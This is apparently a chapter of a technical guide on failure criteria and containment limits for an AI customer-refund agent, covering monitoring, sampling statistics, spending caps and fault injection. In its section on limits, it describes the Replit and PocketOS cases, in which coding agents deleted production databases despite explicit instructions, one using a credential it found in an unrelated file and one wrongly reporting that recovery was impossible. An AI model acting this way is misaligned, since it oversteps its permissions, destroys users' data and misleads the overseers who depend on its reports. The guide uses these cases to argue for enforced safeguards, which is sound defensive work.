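Chen and colleagues give the example of a monitor that raises an incident when more than 4 percent of calls fail within an hour. A lower threshold would catch more real failures but also produce more false alarms. In their data, 11.0 percent of monitor alerts for generative AI services were already false, compared with 3.8 percent for other services. Engineers who investigate false alarms have less time for real incidents and may start to expect that the next alert is false too.

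## Deciding what counts as failure before launch

The retailer has to define what makes a refund wrong before it can set an alarm threshold for wrong refunds. It can first describe the task and the conditions in which the agent should work, then list the ways the agent could fail, turn that list into failure criteria, and finally decide which cases go to a person.

### The task and its operating conditions

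Makers of automated vehicles can't show that a car drives itself safely everywhere, so they state the conditions under which it should. The industry standard SAE J3016 calls the operating conditions under which a driving feature is "specifically designed to function" its operational design domain. A glossary entry, *operational design domain*, gives the example of a feature that drives only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather. Hawkins writes in *Defining the operating environment* that the manufacturer must then show that the vehicle operates safely within those conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control back to the driver.

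Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending the idea to AI systems in general. She argues that without a stated operating envelope, nobody can tractably assess the risks of a general-purpose model, because it has too many possible applications. The refund agent has a narrow job, so its statement can be short:

- *Task:* decide on and pay refunds for goods bought on the retailer's own website, under the published returns policy.
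- *In scope:* conversations in English, returns within 30 days of delivery, refunds to the card the customer used.
- *Out of scope:* fraud reports, disputed card charges, business accounts, injury claims.
- *Required state:* the order database responds, and someone has rebuilt the policy index since the last change to the returns page.

The harness can check most of these conditions itself, which covers Hawkins's point about detection. A check on the last condition would have caught the outdated returns page from the earlier example before any customer asked about it. Malandrino likewise recommends replacing phrases like "helps with customer support" with a closed list of allowed operations and explicitly excluded uses. But Hawkins warns that very detailed descriptions become intractable, and suggests starting with a coarse description and adding detail where experience shows that the system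 is sensitive to it.

The task description also has to cover what the agent may promise. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt flew, applied and got no refund, and an airline representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

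In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information provided by its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal found that the company was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The case shows that a company can have a clear policy and still issue a promise that nobody had decided to allow. Business Law Today points out that this is not a court decision, and it is not evidence about language models because Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. A failure criterion that counted only wrong payments would have missed the chatbot's error, since the airline had paid nothing before the order.

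### Listing the ways to fail

Engineers in aerospace, automotive and medical devices have long used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to find failures before they happen. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes it as a bottom-up method, in which a team goes through the components, asks how each could fail, and predicts the impact. The team records each answer as a row in a table. Two completed rows for the refund agent might look like this:

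| Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect | Severity | Detection today | Change before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy search returns an outdated page | Someone edited the returns page and nobody rebuilt the index | The agent pays for late returns until someone notices | Critical | None, since every call succeeds | Compare the delivery date with the return window before each payment |
| A payment request runs twice | The payment service pays, its reply gets lost, and the harness tries again | A customer receives $80 instead of $40 | Marginal | The finance department finds duplicates at month's end | Give each request a unique number so that the payment service rejects repeats |

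The severity labels come from *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026), which adapts four levels from an American military safety standard and ties each to a response. A catastrophic failure halts automated processing. A critical one needs human review before anyone relies on the result. Marginal failures are sampled periodically, and software handles negligible ones. The outdated page gets a higher severity level than the double payment because one page can cause hundreds of incorrect refunds.

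Khlaaf considers FMEA on its own unsuitable for AI systems. Engineers developed it for hardware parts that fail at random and at known rates, but software failures are systematic, meaning the same design flaw produces the same failure whenever the conditions recur. Because FMEA examines one part at a time, it can also miss failures that arise only when parts interact. Her objection is a good reason to distrust any probability a team writes into the table, but the list of failures is still useful, particularly if it covers the handoffs between components, as both rows above do.

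Boston and colleagues have some evidence that handoffs deserve the attention. They ran an early-stage document-checking system 220 times on synthetic files with planted errors. Because of defects in how the stages fitted together, files with errors looked the same as clean ones. Their severity rules sent 243 findings to people and 10,210 to automated tracking, but that split follows from the rules themselves and doesn't show that the severity labels were right. Most of the researchers work for a company in this business, and they report no production data.

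A language model can help draft the rows of a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, a 2025 review of such tools, reports that models can suggest failures a team might not think of but score severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently, so a person has to validate the result.

### Rules and rates

Some failures on the list are unacceptable even once, and others are tolerable in small numbers. They need different kinds of criterion.

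The refund agent might have an absolute rule that it never refunds more than the customer paid, never pays twice for the same item, and never tells a customer that a refund has gone through before the payment service confirms it. Any breach is an incident. Sampling can't verify a rule like this. If employees review 1,600 refunds and find no double payment, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,600 (at 95 percent confidence), which is five or six double payments a day. Ordinary code therefore has to check every refund, preferably before the money goes out.

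For failures that the retailer can tolerate in small numbers, teams usually set a service-level objective, which Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines as a target value or range for a measured level of service. The retailer's objective could be that at most 0.5 percent of refunds paid each quarter break the returns policy. In Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, a talk by Google staff, one speaker credits the founder of Google's reliability engineering team with realizing that 100 percent is generally the wrong target. Teams without a written objective tend to aim for 100 percent anyway. Google's *Implementing SLOs* describes production systems with some monitoring, no formal objective and "an unspoken goal of 100% uptime".

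An error budget is the amount of failure that a target allows. With a 99.9 percent target, sysdesign-wiki's *Error budget* explains, a service may fail on 0.1 percent of traffic, and a team that has used this up may freeze new features until reliability recovers. The refund agent pays about 270,000 refunds in a 90-day quarter, so a 0.5 percent tolerance gives it a budget of 1,350 wrong refunds, or $54,000. The 1,650 wrong refunds from the rebuilt index in the earlier example would exceed the whole quarter's budget. Google's *Embracing Risk* describes tracking quarterly targets weekly or even daily, so that a team can fix a deviation while some of the budget remains.

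The retailer can count failed web requests exactly, but it can only estimate wrong refunds from a sample. With 100 reviews a day and a true rate of 0.5 percent, the quarter's estimate would typically fall between about 950 and 1,750 wrong refunds. Freezing releases because the estimate went over 1,350 by a few would be a mistake.

The criterion should also cover refunds that the agent wrongly refuses. About 7,000 of the 10,000 daily conversations end without a payment, and a review of paid refunds doesn't include them, so an agent that refused every refund would still meet the 0.5 percent target.

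### When the agent must hand over

For the handover rules, Educative's two tests, severity and reversibility, give four combinations:

| | The retailer can easily undo it | The retailer can't easily undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | The agent acts alone, for example by sending a new return label | The agent acts alone and employees review a sample, as with a $40 refund within policy |
| Severe | The agent acts and a person checks the same day, for example after it locks an account that shows signs of misuse | A person decides first, for example on a refund above $100 or an injury claim |

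The retailer could in theory ask for a wrong $40 refund back, but collecting it would probably cost more than $40, so the refund belongs in the right-hand column. Malandrino proposes that an agent ask for approval before any irreversible action. Applied literally, this rule would require a person to approve all 3,000 refunds a day, which would take about 100 hours at two minutes each. His own sample table is more practical, with refunds under €50 paid automatically and the rest sent to a person.

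A complete handover rule also states who receives the case, how soon they must respond and what happens in the meantime. For example, a rule might read, "If a refund exceeds $100, the harness withholds payment and sends the conversation to the refunds desk, which answers within one working day." The harness can read the amount from the payment request, but other conditions are harder to detect. Software has to interpret a message to recognize that a customer is reporting fraud, and it will miss some reports. The team should test such a trigger on past messages before relying on it.

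### Why stated confidence is a weak trigger

Malandrino's triggers for handing over include low model confidence, which is easy to check because the harness only has to prompt the model for an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. This estimate is a useful trigger only if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 80 percent of the answers given with 80 percent confidence are right, or if it is at least lower for failures than for successes. Recent tests on agents show problems with both.

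In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, then reviewed each finished solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73 percent | 35 percent |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77 percent | 22 percent |
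| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61 percent | 27 percent |

The estimates also barely separated good solutions from bad ones. When one successful and one failed solution were picked at random, the successful one had the higher estimate only 51 to 58 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 percent by chance. In these standard reviews, 72 percent of the failed solutions got an estimate of at least 70 percent, so a rule that handed over only solutions with estimates below 70 percent would have let all of those failures through.

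Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs instead of judging correctness cut that share to 45 percent, at roughly twice the cost. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the change lowered estimates for good and bad solutions by about the same amount, so it didn't help identify which ones would fail. Programming tasks are harder than handling most refunds, the sample is small, and newer models may do better.

Other tests had similar results. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) followed agents built on four models for up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared late. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent estimated how often a repeat analysis would give a higher result than the original.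 Its estimates correlated only moderately with the actual frequencies (0.34) when the data contained a real signal, and weakly (0.18) when there was none.

Retrieval may make the problem worse for an agent that looks up policies. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that evidence-fetching tools such as web search systematically cause overconfidence. An outdated returns page could plausibly have the same effect, because it gives the model a clear rule to cite.

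Confidence scores still have some value. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that they were useful for ranking cases, though they shouldn't be read as probabilities until they are recalibrated, or adjusted to match observed success rates. Models can also learn to give better ones. *DualStake* (2026) describes training methods that reward a model for accurate confidence as well as correct answers, and cites earlier work in which stated confidence was often better calibrated than the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. But recalibration requires past cases that someone has graded as right or wrong. The retailer can't grade them without a failure criterion, so confidence scores can't replace one.

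### Checks that don't rely on the agent's own estimate

The most dependable check compares the refund with the order record. Code can confirm that the item arrived less than 30 days ago, that the amount matches the price and that nobody has refunded it before. It can do this for all 3,000 refunds a day at almost no cost. It can't show whether the kettle was cracked, and it will repeat any mistake in the order record.

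People can judge cases that code can't, but they can review only a sample, and they sometimes disagree. A second model can grade every conversation, an approach called LLM-as-a-judge. Its errors matter much more than one might expect when failures are rare.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by two numbers. Sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of correct answers that it marks correct, and specificity, *q*₀, is the share of incorrect answers that it marks incorrect. If the true share of correct answers is θ, the judge marks this share correct:

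p = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀)

Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Such a judge would mark 10.3 percent of the refund agent's refunds as wrong when 0.5 percent were. If the true rate doubled to 1 percent, the judge's figure would rise only to 10.6 percent, a change few people would notice on a chart.

The formula can be turned around to recover the true share:

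θ = (p + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

This works well if the team knows the judge's error rates exactly. If it estimates the sensitivity at 0.91 instead of the true 0.90, the corrected figure for wrong refunds comes out at 2.1 percent, over four times the true rate. If it estimates 0.89, more than 100 percent of refunds appear to be correct. People have to grade some cases anyway to find the error rates, and Lee and colleagues work out when the team would do better to skip the judge and estimate the failure rate directly from those grades. Under their condition, a judge for the refund agent would have to be right about 99.5 percent of the time, on both correct and wrong refunds, to be worth using to measure the failure rate. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, met the condition, although one judge did on an easier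 benchmark.

A judge's quality also depends on what it is grading. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured it with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. Two judges graded two models' answers to exam questions, and J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67. One judge scored 0.53 on one model's biology answers and 0.18 on the other's. A retailer that measures its judge once and then changes the refund agent's model may therefore be correcting the judge's results with the wrong error rates. In Fiedler's test, using one set of error rates for two models produced a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

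The judge is more useful for choosing which refunds people should read. With the error rates above, it would flag about 309 refunds a day, and 10 or 11 of those refunds would be wrong. That is 3.4 percent of flagged refunds, compared with 0.5 percent of all refunds, so a reviewer who reads only flagged refunds would find mistakes almost seven times as fast as someone reading refunds at random.

### How many refunds to review

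Suppose the retailer tolerates 0.5 percent wrong refunds (*p*₀) and wants to know if the rate has doubled to 1 percent (*p*₁). It accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise. The standard approximation for the number of reviews is:

n = [(*z*α√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*β√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

Here *z*α is 1.645, for a one-sided 5 percent test, and *z*β is 0.842, for 80 percent power:

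n = [(0.116 + 0.084) / 0.005]² ≈ 1,600

Employees reviewing 1,600 refunds would expect to find 8 wrong ones at the tolerated rate and 16 at double that rate, and the retailer would raise the alarm at 13. At 100 reviews a day, checking all 1,600 takes 16 days. If the rate has doubled, the agent pays 15 more wrong refunds a day than the retailer tolerates, which adds up to 240 extra wrong refunds, worth $9,600, over the 16 days.

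| Method | Reviews needed | Days | Extra wrong refunds | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, 100 a day | 1,600 | 16 | 240 | $9,600 |
| Random sample, 400 a day | 1,600 | 4 | 60 | $2,400 |
| 100 a day from a high-risk fifth | 390 | 4 | 60 | $2,400 |
| 100 a day from the judge's flags | 250 | 2.5 | 38 | $1,500 |
| Code checks all 3,000 a day | 1,600 | 0.5 | 8 | $320 |

A larger sample reveals a rise in the error rate sooner but may not be worth the money. If a review takes five minutes, 100 reviews fill one employee's day and 400 fill four employees' days. At $200 a day each, the three additional employees cost $600 every day, even when nothing is wrong, and save $7,200 per incident. They pay for themselves only if the error rate doubles more than once every 12 days.

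Targeting achieves the same speed with one employee. The third row assumes that a fifth of refunds, such as those close to the 30-day limit, contain four-fifths of the mistakes, so the mistake rate within that group rises from 2 to 4 percent. But a new kind of mistake may appear outside that group. The retailer should keep some reviews random to catch those mistakes and to estimate the overall rate for the error budget. The last row applies only to mistakes that code can recognize from the order record.

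Large rises are much easier to detect. A jump from 0.5 to 5 percent would show up in about 60 random reviews, less than one day's work. The 16-day estimate is somewhat optimistic because it holds only if every review in the sample dates from after the rise and the retailer runs the test only once. If an employee tests the running total every morning, the chance of a false alarm climbs well above 5 percent. Statistical methods for repeated testing can correct this, but they usually require more reviews.

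### Signs of a badly written criterion

Two employees could read "The agent should handle at least 99.5 percent of refund requests correctly" very differently. The target allows 50 mistakes a day if it covers every conversation, or 15 if it covers only paid refunds. "Correctly" could mean within the returns policy or to the customer's satisfaction. The target also has no time period or consequence, so it's unclear whether a bad week counts as failure, and nobody has to do anything about one.

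Other criteria are clear but unworkable. A retailer that reviews 20 refunds a month would need more than six years to collect the 1,600 it takes to detect a rate doubling from 0.5 percent. A criterion may also depend on facts that nobody records, such as which version of the policy the harness supplied, or on the agent's own report that it followed the rules. "The policy index is up to date" is a useful operating condition but a poor failure criterion, since the agent can pay a wrong refund even when the index is up to date.

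The retailer can test a draft criterion by having two employees independently grade the same 50 past refunds. If they disagree about one refund, their disagreement rate is 2 percent, four times the failure rate that the criterion is supposed to measure.

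## Limiting how far a failure can spread

A failure criterion reveals wrong refunds only after the retailer has paid them, so the retailer also needs a containment limit, such as allowing the refund agent to pay no more than $7,500 in any hour. The retailer could write this limit in the system prompt or program the payment service to keep a running total and refuse any request that would exceed the limit.

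With only the sentence in the prompt, nothing stops the payment if the model generates a tool call that ignores it. The model also couldn't follow this rule reliably, because its input in each conversation doesn't include what other conversations have paid. The payment service's limit is a bound because it applies regardless of what the model generates.

AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, which summarizes the company's 2026 submission to the US standards agency NIST, recommends the same division, with fixed controls outside the model determining which tools an agent can use, what operations it can perform and what data it can reach. AWS's reasons are that models are probabilistic and that attackers can override a prompt by planting instructions in text the model reads. AWS sells such controls, so it has an interest in recommending them, but two widely reported database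 deletions support the recommendation.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. Replit lets people create software by describing what they want. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, and by SaaStr's account he repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted a live database with 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

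The freeze existed only in the conversation. Replit used a single database for both development and the live app, and the agent could write to it. SaaStr admits its team never suspected that the two shared a database, and says nobody could have enforced a real freeze on Replit's architecture.

The data was recoverable, although the agent had told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work", he wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes, but according to SaaStr, the agent had no access to that documentation.

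Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The changes he announced included separate development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan (Fortune, 2025). SaaStr welcomed the separate databases but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent now reads live data through a read replica, a copy that accepts no changes. If the model generates a delete command for production, the command fails. The agent can still affect production indirectly when the user publishes a new version, because Replit then applies changes in the development database's structure to production. These could remove a column of live data. Replit flags such changes and waits for the user's approval.

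### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On April 24, 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database, the coding tool Cursor was running Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. After running into a credential mismatch, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds, according to PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The next morning, drivers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings.

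Crane says that both Cursor's rules and his own project's rules told the agent not to take destructive actions. When he asked for an explanation, the model generated a statement that it had violated every principle it was given. The statement is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model generated it afterward in response to an accusing question. One rule it quoted is more informative. That rule prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, unless the user asked for them. A request to delete a volume at a hosting company isn't a git command, so an agent could have followed that rule and still deleted the database.

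Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been restricted. Crane, who had created the token to add and remove web domains, says that every Railway token is "effectively root", with no way to restrict it by operation, environment or resource. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, but that this one had access to the whole account. He concedes that the process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave the token more access than the work required. Crane therefore seems to be wrong about environments, but he may still be right about operations, since Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for third-party apps that act for a user. A token restricted to the production project might still have been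 able to delete that project's volumes.

Railway kept volumes for 48 hours when they were deleted through its dashboard, but deleted them immediately when the request came through its programming interface (API). The volume's backups seemed to have disappeared with it, and Crane restored a three-month-old copy. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything newer, though it eventually recovered all the data. Abdelwahab says that the company keeps separate offsite backups for disasters, and that the API deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

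Railway's staff already knew that the two routes differed. Eleven days earlier, in *Postgress volume lost*, a customer (antjanlaban, 2026) reported deleting the wrong production volume through the same API while trying to fix a configuration conflict. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made through the dashboard. The customer doesn't mention an AI agent, so the missing safeguard was evidently a risk for human users too.

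Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that volume deletes made through the API can now also be undone for 48 hours. A token with account-wide access can still delete every volume, and the owner has two days to notice, so Abdelwahab's claim that the issue can't happen again is too strong.

The dashboard's confirmation step made no difference at PocketOS because the agent could run its own commands and contact the API directly. A limit in one interface applies only to requests made through it. The refund agent can't run arbitrary commands, so all its tool calls go through the harness. But a bug in the harness could cause repeated payments, so the retailer should put its spending limit in the payment service.

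### Credentials and approvals

*Appendix A* of AWS's Agentic AI Lens, a catalog of recommended practices for building agents, lists every practice and rates the risk of leaving it out. It rates the risk as "high" for leaving out minimum permissions, tiered approval or protection against duplicate actions. These ratings are AWS's judgment, and the appendix cites no incident data for them, but they are still a useful statement of current practice.

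A credential should cover one task and then expire. When the kettle customer starts a conversation, the harness can obtain a credential that lasts 15 minutes and only allows reading this customer's orders and requesting refunds on them. If the customer's message tricks the model into requesting another person's order, the database rejects the request. AWS's *Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends temporary credentials of this kind, with tighter bounds for high-risk operations. The team also needs to search the agent's files and settings for other credentials. At PocketOS, the agent could use any credential it had access to, whatever Crane had created it for.

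AWS's *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. The agent performs some on its own, notifies a person about others, and waits for approval before the rest. The retailer's handover rule already sends refunds above $100 to a person, but it limits the agent only if the payment service enforces it. The service should refuse any refund above $100 that lacks an approval record from the refunds desk. The record should name the order and the amount, so that nobody can use one approval for a different payment. The agent's credential must not allow it to create these records.

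### Caps on money, actions and time

The refund agent pays an average of $5,000 an hour, so a cap of $7,500 leaves some room for busy periods. Suppose a fault puts the agent in a loop that issues 1,000 refunds of $100 an hour. Staff need three hours to detect the problem and half an hour to stop it. The most the retailer can lose is the hourly rate multiplied by the total time:

exposure = maximum payout per hour × (hours to detect + hours to stop)

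Without a cap, this comes to $100,000 × 3.5, or $350,000. With the cap, it is $7,500 × 3.5, or $26,250. The $26,250 includes any legitimate refunds paid during that time, since the cap counts all payments.

The lower figure applies if the payment service spreads the allowance evenly, at $125 a minute. But many rate limits reset on the hour, so if the loop ran for three and a half hours, for example from 12:50 to 4:20, it could spend the full allowance in each of five clock hours.

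| How the payment service applies the limit | Most it can pay in 3.5 hours |
|---|---|
| No cap | $350,000 |
| $7,500 per clock hour | $37,500 |
| $7,500 an hour, spread evenly | $26,250 |
| $7,500 in any 60 minutes, then no payments until an employee resets it | $7,500 |

The last row limits losses the most but is the worst for customers, because the loop would reach $7,500 within about five minutes and every legitimate refund after that would have to wait for the employee. A warning at $6,000 would give staff a chance to investigate before payments stop.

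A cap of $7,500 an hour allows about 187 refunds of $40 each, and the retailer averages 125 an hour. Refunds could easily exceed the cap in the week after a holiday. The retailer can set the cap just above its busiest legitimate hour of the past year, or let a named manager raise it for a few days.

The cap does little to limit slow faults. If 5 percent of refunds are wrong at normal volume, the agent pays about $250 an hour in wrong refunds and probably never reaches the limit. Over eleven days that comes to $66,000, more than the fast loop can pay under the cap. Only the failure criteria and regular reviews would catch this kind of fault.

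Other caps apply to single conversations. A normal conversation takes 13 model and tool calls, so the harness might stop after 40 calls or five minutes of running time and pass the case to an employee. The payment service can also limit how many refunds each customer receives per day.

A delay can work better than a cap. Suppose the payment service holds each refund for four hours before sending it. If staff detect and stop a fault within three and a half hours, they can cancel every wrong refund it caused. Most customers wouldn't mind, since card refunds often take days to arrive anyway.

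### Checks between components

A typed interface specifies what one component may send another. The refund tool's interface could require an order number, an item number, an amount with two decimals and a reason from a fixed list. If the model generates "about 40 dollars" as the amount, the harness rejects the request and returns an error, and the model can try again. The designer can also exclude dangerous options. If the interface has no field for a card number, the model can't specify a different card for the refund.

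A correctly formatted request, such as a $40 refund for a kettle delivered 45 days ago, can still be wrong. AWS therefore recommends checking meaning as well as format, for example by validating date ranges, applying rules that compare several fields, and confirming that the data are fresh. For the refund agent, code would compare the delivery date with the return window and check that the amount doesn't exceed the price paid. It should also check the policy index against the returns page before the model uses a search result. In *Design workflows in stages with incremental recovery*, AWS also recommends validating each stage's output before the next stage starts, so that errors don't carry over unnoticed.

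### Duplicate and half-finished actions

If a reply from the payment service is lost, the harness may pay a refund twice, as in the retailer's list of failures. *Agentic AI in Production*, a 2026 blog post, argues that duplicated actions like this cause more incidents than the model does. It gives no count, but the problem is well known in ordinary distributed software.

The remedy is to make the payment idempotent, so that repeating the request has the same effect as making it once. The harness attaches a key to each request. The payment service stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result without paying again.

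The key prevents a duplicate refund only if the retry uses the same key as the first attempt. A random number generated for each attempt would make the retry look like a new refund. AWS's *Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends deriving the key from the operation's inputs. If the key includes the amount, and the model generates $40.00 the first time and $39.99 the second, the customer gets both refunds. If it includes only the order and the product, a customer with two broken mugs from the same order can get a refund for just one. A key built from the order number and the number of the individual item avoids both problems.

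Some tasks fail halfway through. The harness might cancel a replacement shipment and then fail to pay the refund, leaving the customer with neither. A compensating action reverses a completed step when a later one fails, in this case by reinstating the shipment. tianpan.co advises recording the compensating action before taking the original step, so that a crash right after the step can't leave the harness without instructions for undoing it. The compensating action needs its own idempotency key, or a retry might ship two kettles. Payments are hard to reverse this way because the retailer can't easily get $40 back from a customer, so the harness should pay only after every other step has succeeded.

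### Circuit breakers, isolation and fallbacks

If the payment service slows down, hundreds of conversations may wait for it and send retries that slow it further. A circuit breaker cuts the connection. nischalhp, a practitioner's blog, traces the idea in software to Hystrix, a library that Netflix built to keep one slow service from bringing down the rest. A circuit breaker has three states:

- *Closed:* calls go through, and the breaker counts failures.
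- *Open:* after, say, five failures in a row, the breaker rejects every call immediately for one minute.
- *Half-open:* after the minute, it lets one trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again.

At about two refunds a minute, five failures would take roughly two and a half minutes, or less with retries. But a circuit breaker normally counts only timeouts and error codes, and a wrong refund produces neither. The retailer can add a second breaker that counts other failures, such as requests rejected by the date check. If the check rejects 20 requests in ten minutes, the agent is probably working from the wrong policy, and the breaker should stop all refunds. An employee should reset this breaker, rather than letting it close automatically after a successful trial call, because one correct refund is weak evidence that the next hundred will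 be correct.

Isolation keeps a fault in one component from affecting others. AWS's *Establish modular, fault-isolated layers* suggests separating computing, memory, reasoning, coordination and tools, and letting staff switch off one tool while the rest keep running. If the retailer disables only the payment tool, the agent can still handle the 7,000 or so daily conversations that end without a refund. Backups need isolation too. Crane complained that Railway kept a volume's backups in the same "blast radius" as the original, so one request could delete both.

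The same AWS guidance recommends fallbacks for failed components, such as a different model or a cached answer in place of a fresh search. These keep the service running, but they can hide the fault. If the policy search breaks and the harness switches to a cached returns page without raising an alert, neither customers nor engineers notice. Two weeks later, the page is out of date and the agent starts approving late returns. Monitoring should therefore record each use of a fallback, and each fallback should have a time limit. A fallback model also needs its own tests before launch, since its error rate may differ from the main model's.

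### When a check can't run

Any check may be unavailable, so the team has to decide in advance whether the system will then refuse the action (fail closed) or allow it (fail open).

For refunds, the retailer should fail closed. If the order database is down for two hours, about 250 refunds worth $10,000 have to wait, but the customers get their money later the same day. If the agent pays without checking the orders, the retailer probably won't recover the wrong payments.

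Failing open makes sense when a refusal would do more harm than an occasional mistake and someone can correct the mistake afterward. For example, if a tool that grades the politeness of replies stops working, the retailer should keep answering customers and grade the conversations later. A tool that issues return labels could fail open or closed, since an unused label costs almost nothing.

Some checks don't fit either option well. If the software that recognizes injury claims stops working and the check fails open, the agent may try to settle an injury with a $40 refund. If the check fails closed, the harness should send the unchecked conversations to employees so that injured customers still get an answer. That may be 10,000 conversations a day, far more than employees can handle, so the retailer needs a simpler backup, such as a keyword search for "burn", "cut" and "hospital".

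### Measured effects and costs

Good measurements of these mechanisms are scarce. Paul and Nandy, whose slides also describe the system that went wrong unnoticed for 11 days, deliberately caused faults in a six-component system and compared groups of similar incidents with and without each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Reported reduction in failures |
|---|---|
| Typed interfaces | 92 percent |
| Circuit breakers | 89 percent |
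| Checks on meaning between components | 81 percent |
| Checks on output quality | 73 percent |
| Isolation of components | 64 percent |

The percentages can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. For example, the figure for circuit breakers covers faults spreading between components, while the one for checks on meaning covers silent declines in quality. The slides don't give the number of runs, margins of error or absolute failure rates, so a reader can't tell whether 89 percent means 90 fewer failures or nine.

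Paul and Nandy also report that any single mechanism shortened the average repair time by at most 40 percent, while three or more together shortened it by 71 percent. Teams that use several mechanisms may also be better staffed, and the slides don't show how well the matching accounted for that. The results support combining mechanisms, which also makes sense because each one stops a different kind of fault. But the evidence is too weak for a team to promise its management a 71 percent reduction.

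If every refund over $100 needs human approval and 5 percent of 3,000 daily refunds exceed that amount, the refunds desk has to review 150 a day, which takes five hours at two minutes each. If 1 percent of those are wrong, the employee clicks "approve" about 99 times for every refund that should be refused, and may well stop reading them. AWS warns that approval then becomes a reflex and that liability shifts to people whom the process has set up to fail. It recommends requiring approval only for actions with serious consequences.

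AWS also suggests relaxing approval for one type of operation at a time, once records show that the agent's proposals, the reviewers' decisions and the outcomes have agreed over a long period. Agreement between agent and reviewer means little if the reviewer approves everything. To check for this, the retailer can add a few fake refund requests with obvious mistakes each week, block the payment service from paying them, and count how many the reviewer catches.

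### Testing the limits

In fault injection, engineers deliberately break a component and watch what happens. The retailer should do this in a test environment with a simulated payment service, before launch and after any change to the model, prompt, tools or limits.

| Injected fault | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The payment service pays but drops its reply | One payment, however often the harness retries |
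| The harness requests 1,000 refunds of $100 | Payments stop at the cap and staff receive an alert |
| The order database stops responding | No refund, and the customer gets a case number |
| The policy search returns last year's returns page | The date check rejects late returns |
| An engineer uses the agent's credential to edit an order | The database refuses |
| The policy search fails ten times and then recovers | The circuit breaker opens, makes a trial call and closes |

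Engineers should send the forbidden requests directly to the service that enforces the limit instead of asking the model to generate them. If a tester tells the agent to refund $10,000 and the model declines, the test shows only that the model declined this time. The payment service never received a request, so its limit remains untested.

A shutdown drill also tests the people. Someone raises a simulated alarm without warning, preferably at night, and an employee who didn't build the agent has to stop all refunds using only the written instructions. The team measures the time from the alarm until the payment service records its last payment. AWS's *Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends rehearsing emergency procedures regularly and measuring the response time. It also warns against storing the instructions on systems that depend on the failed agent, because staff may be unable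 to open them.

Drills often uncover delays that nobody included in the half hour. The switch may stop new conversations while the harness keeps processing refunds already in the queue. A temporary credential may keep working until it expires, so one that lasts an hour could allow another $7,500 in payments while employees believe the agent is off.

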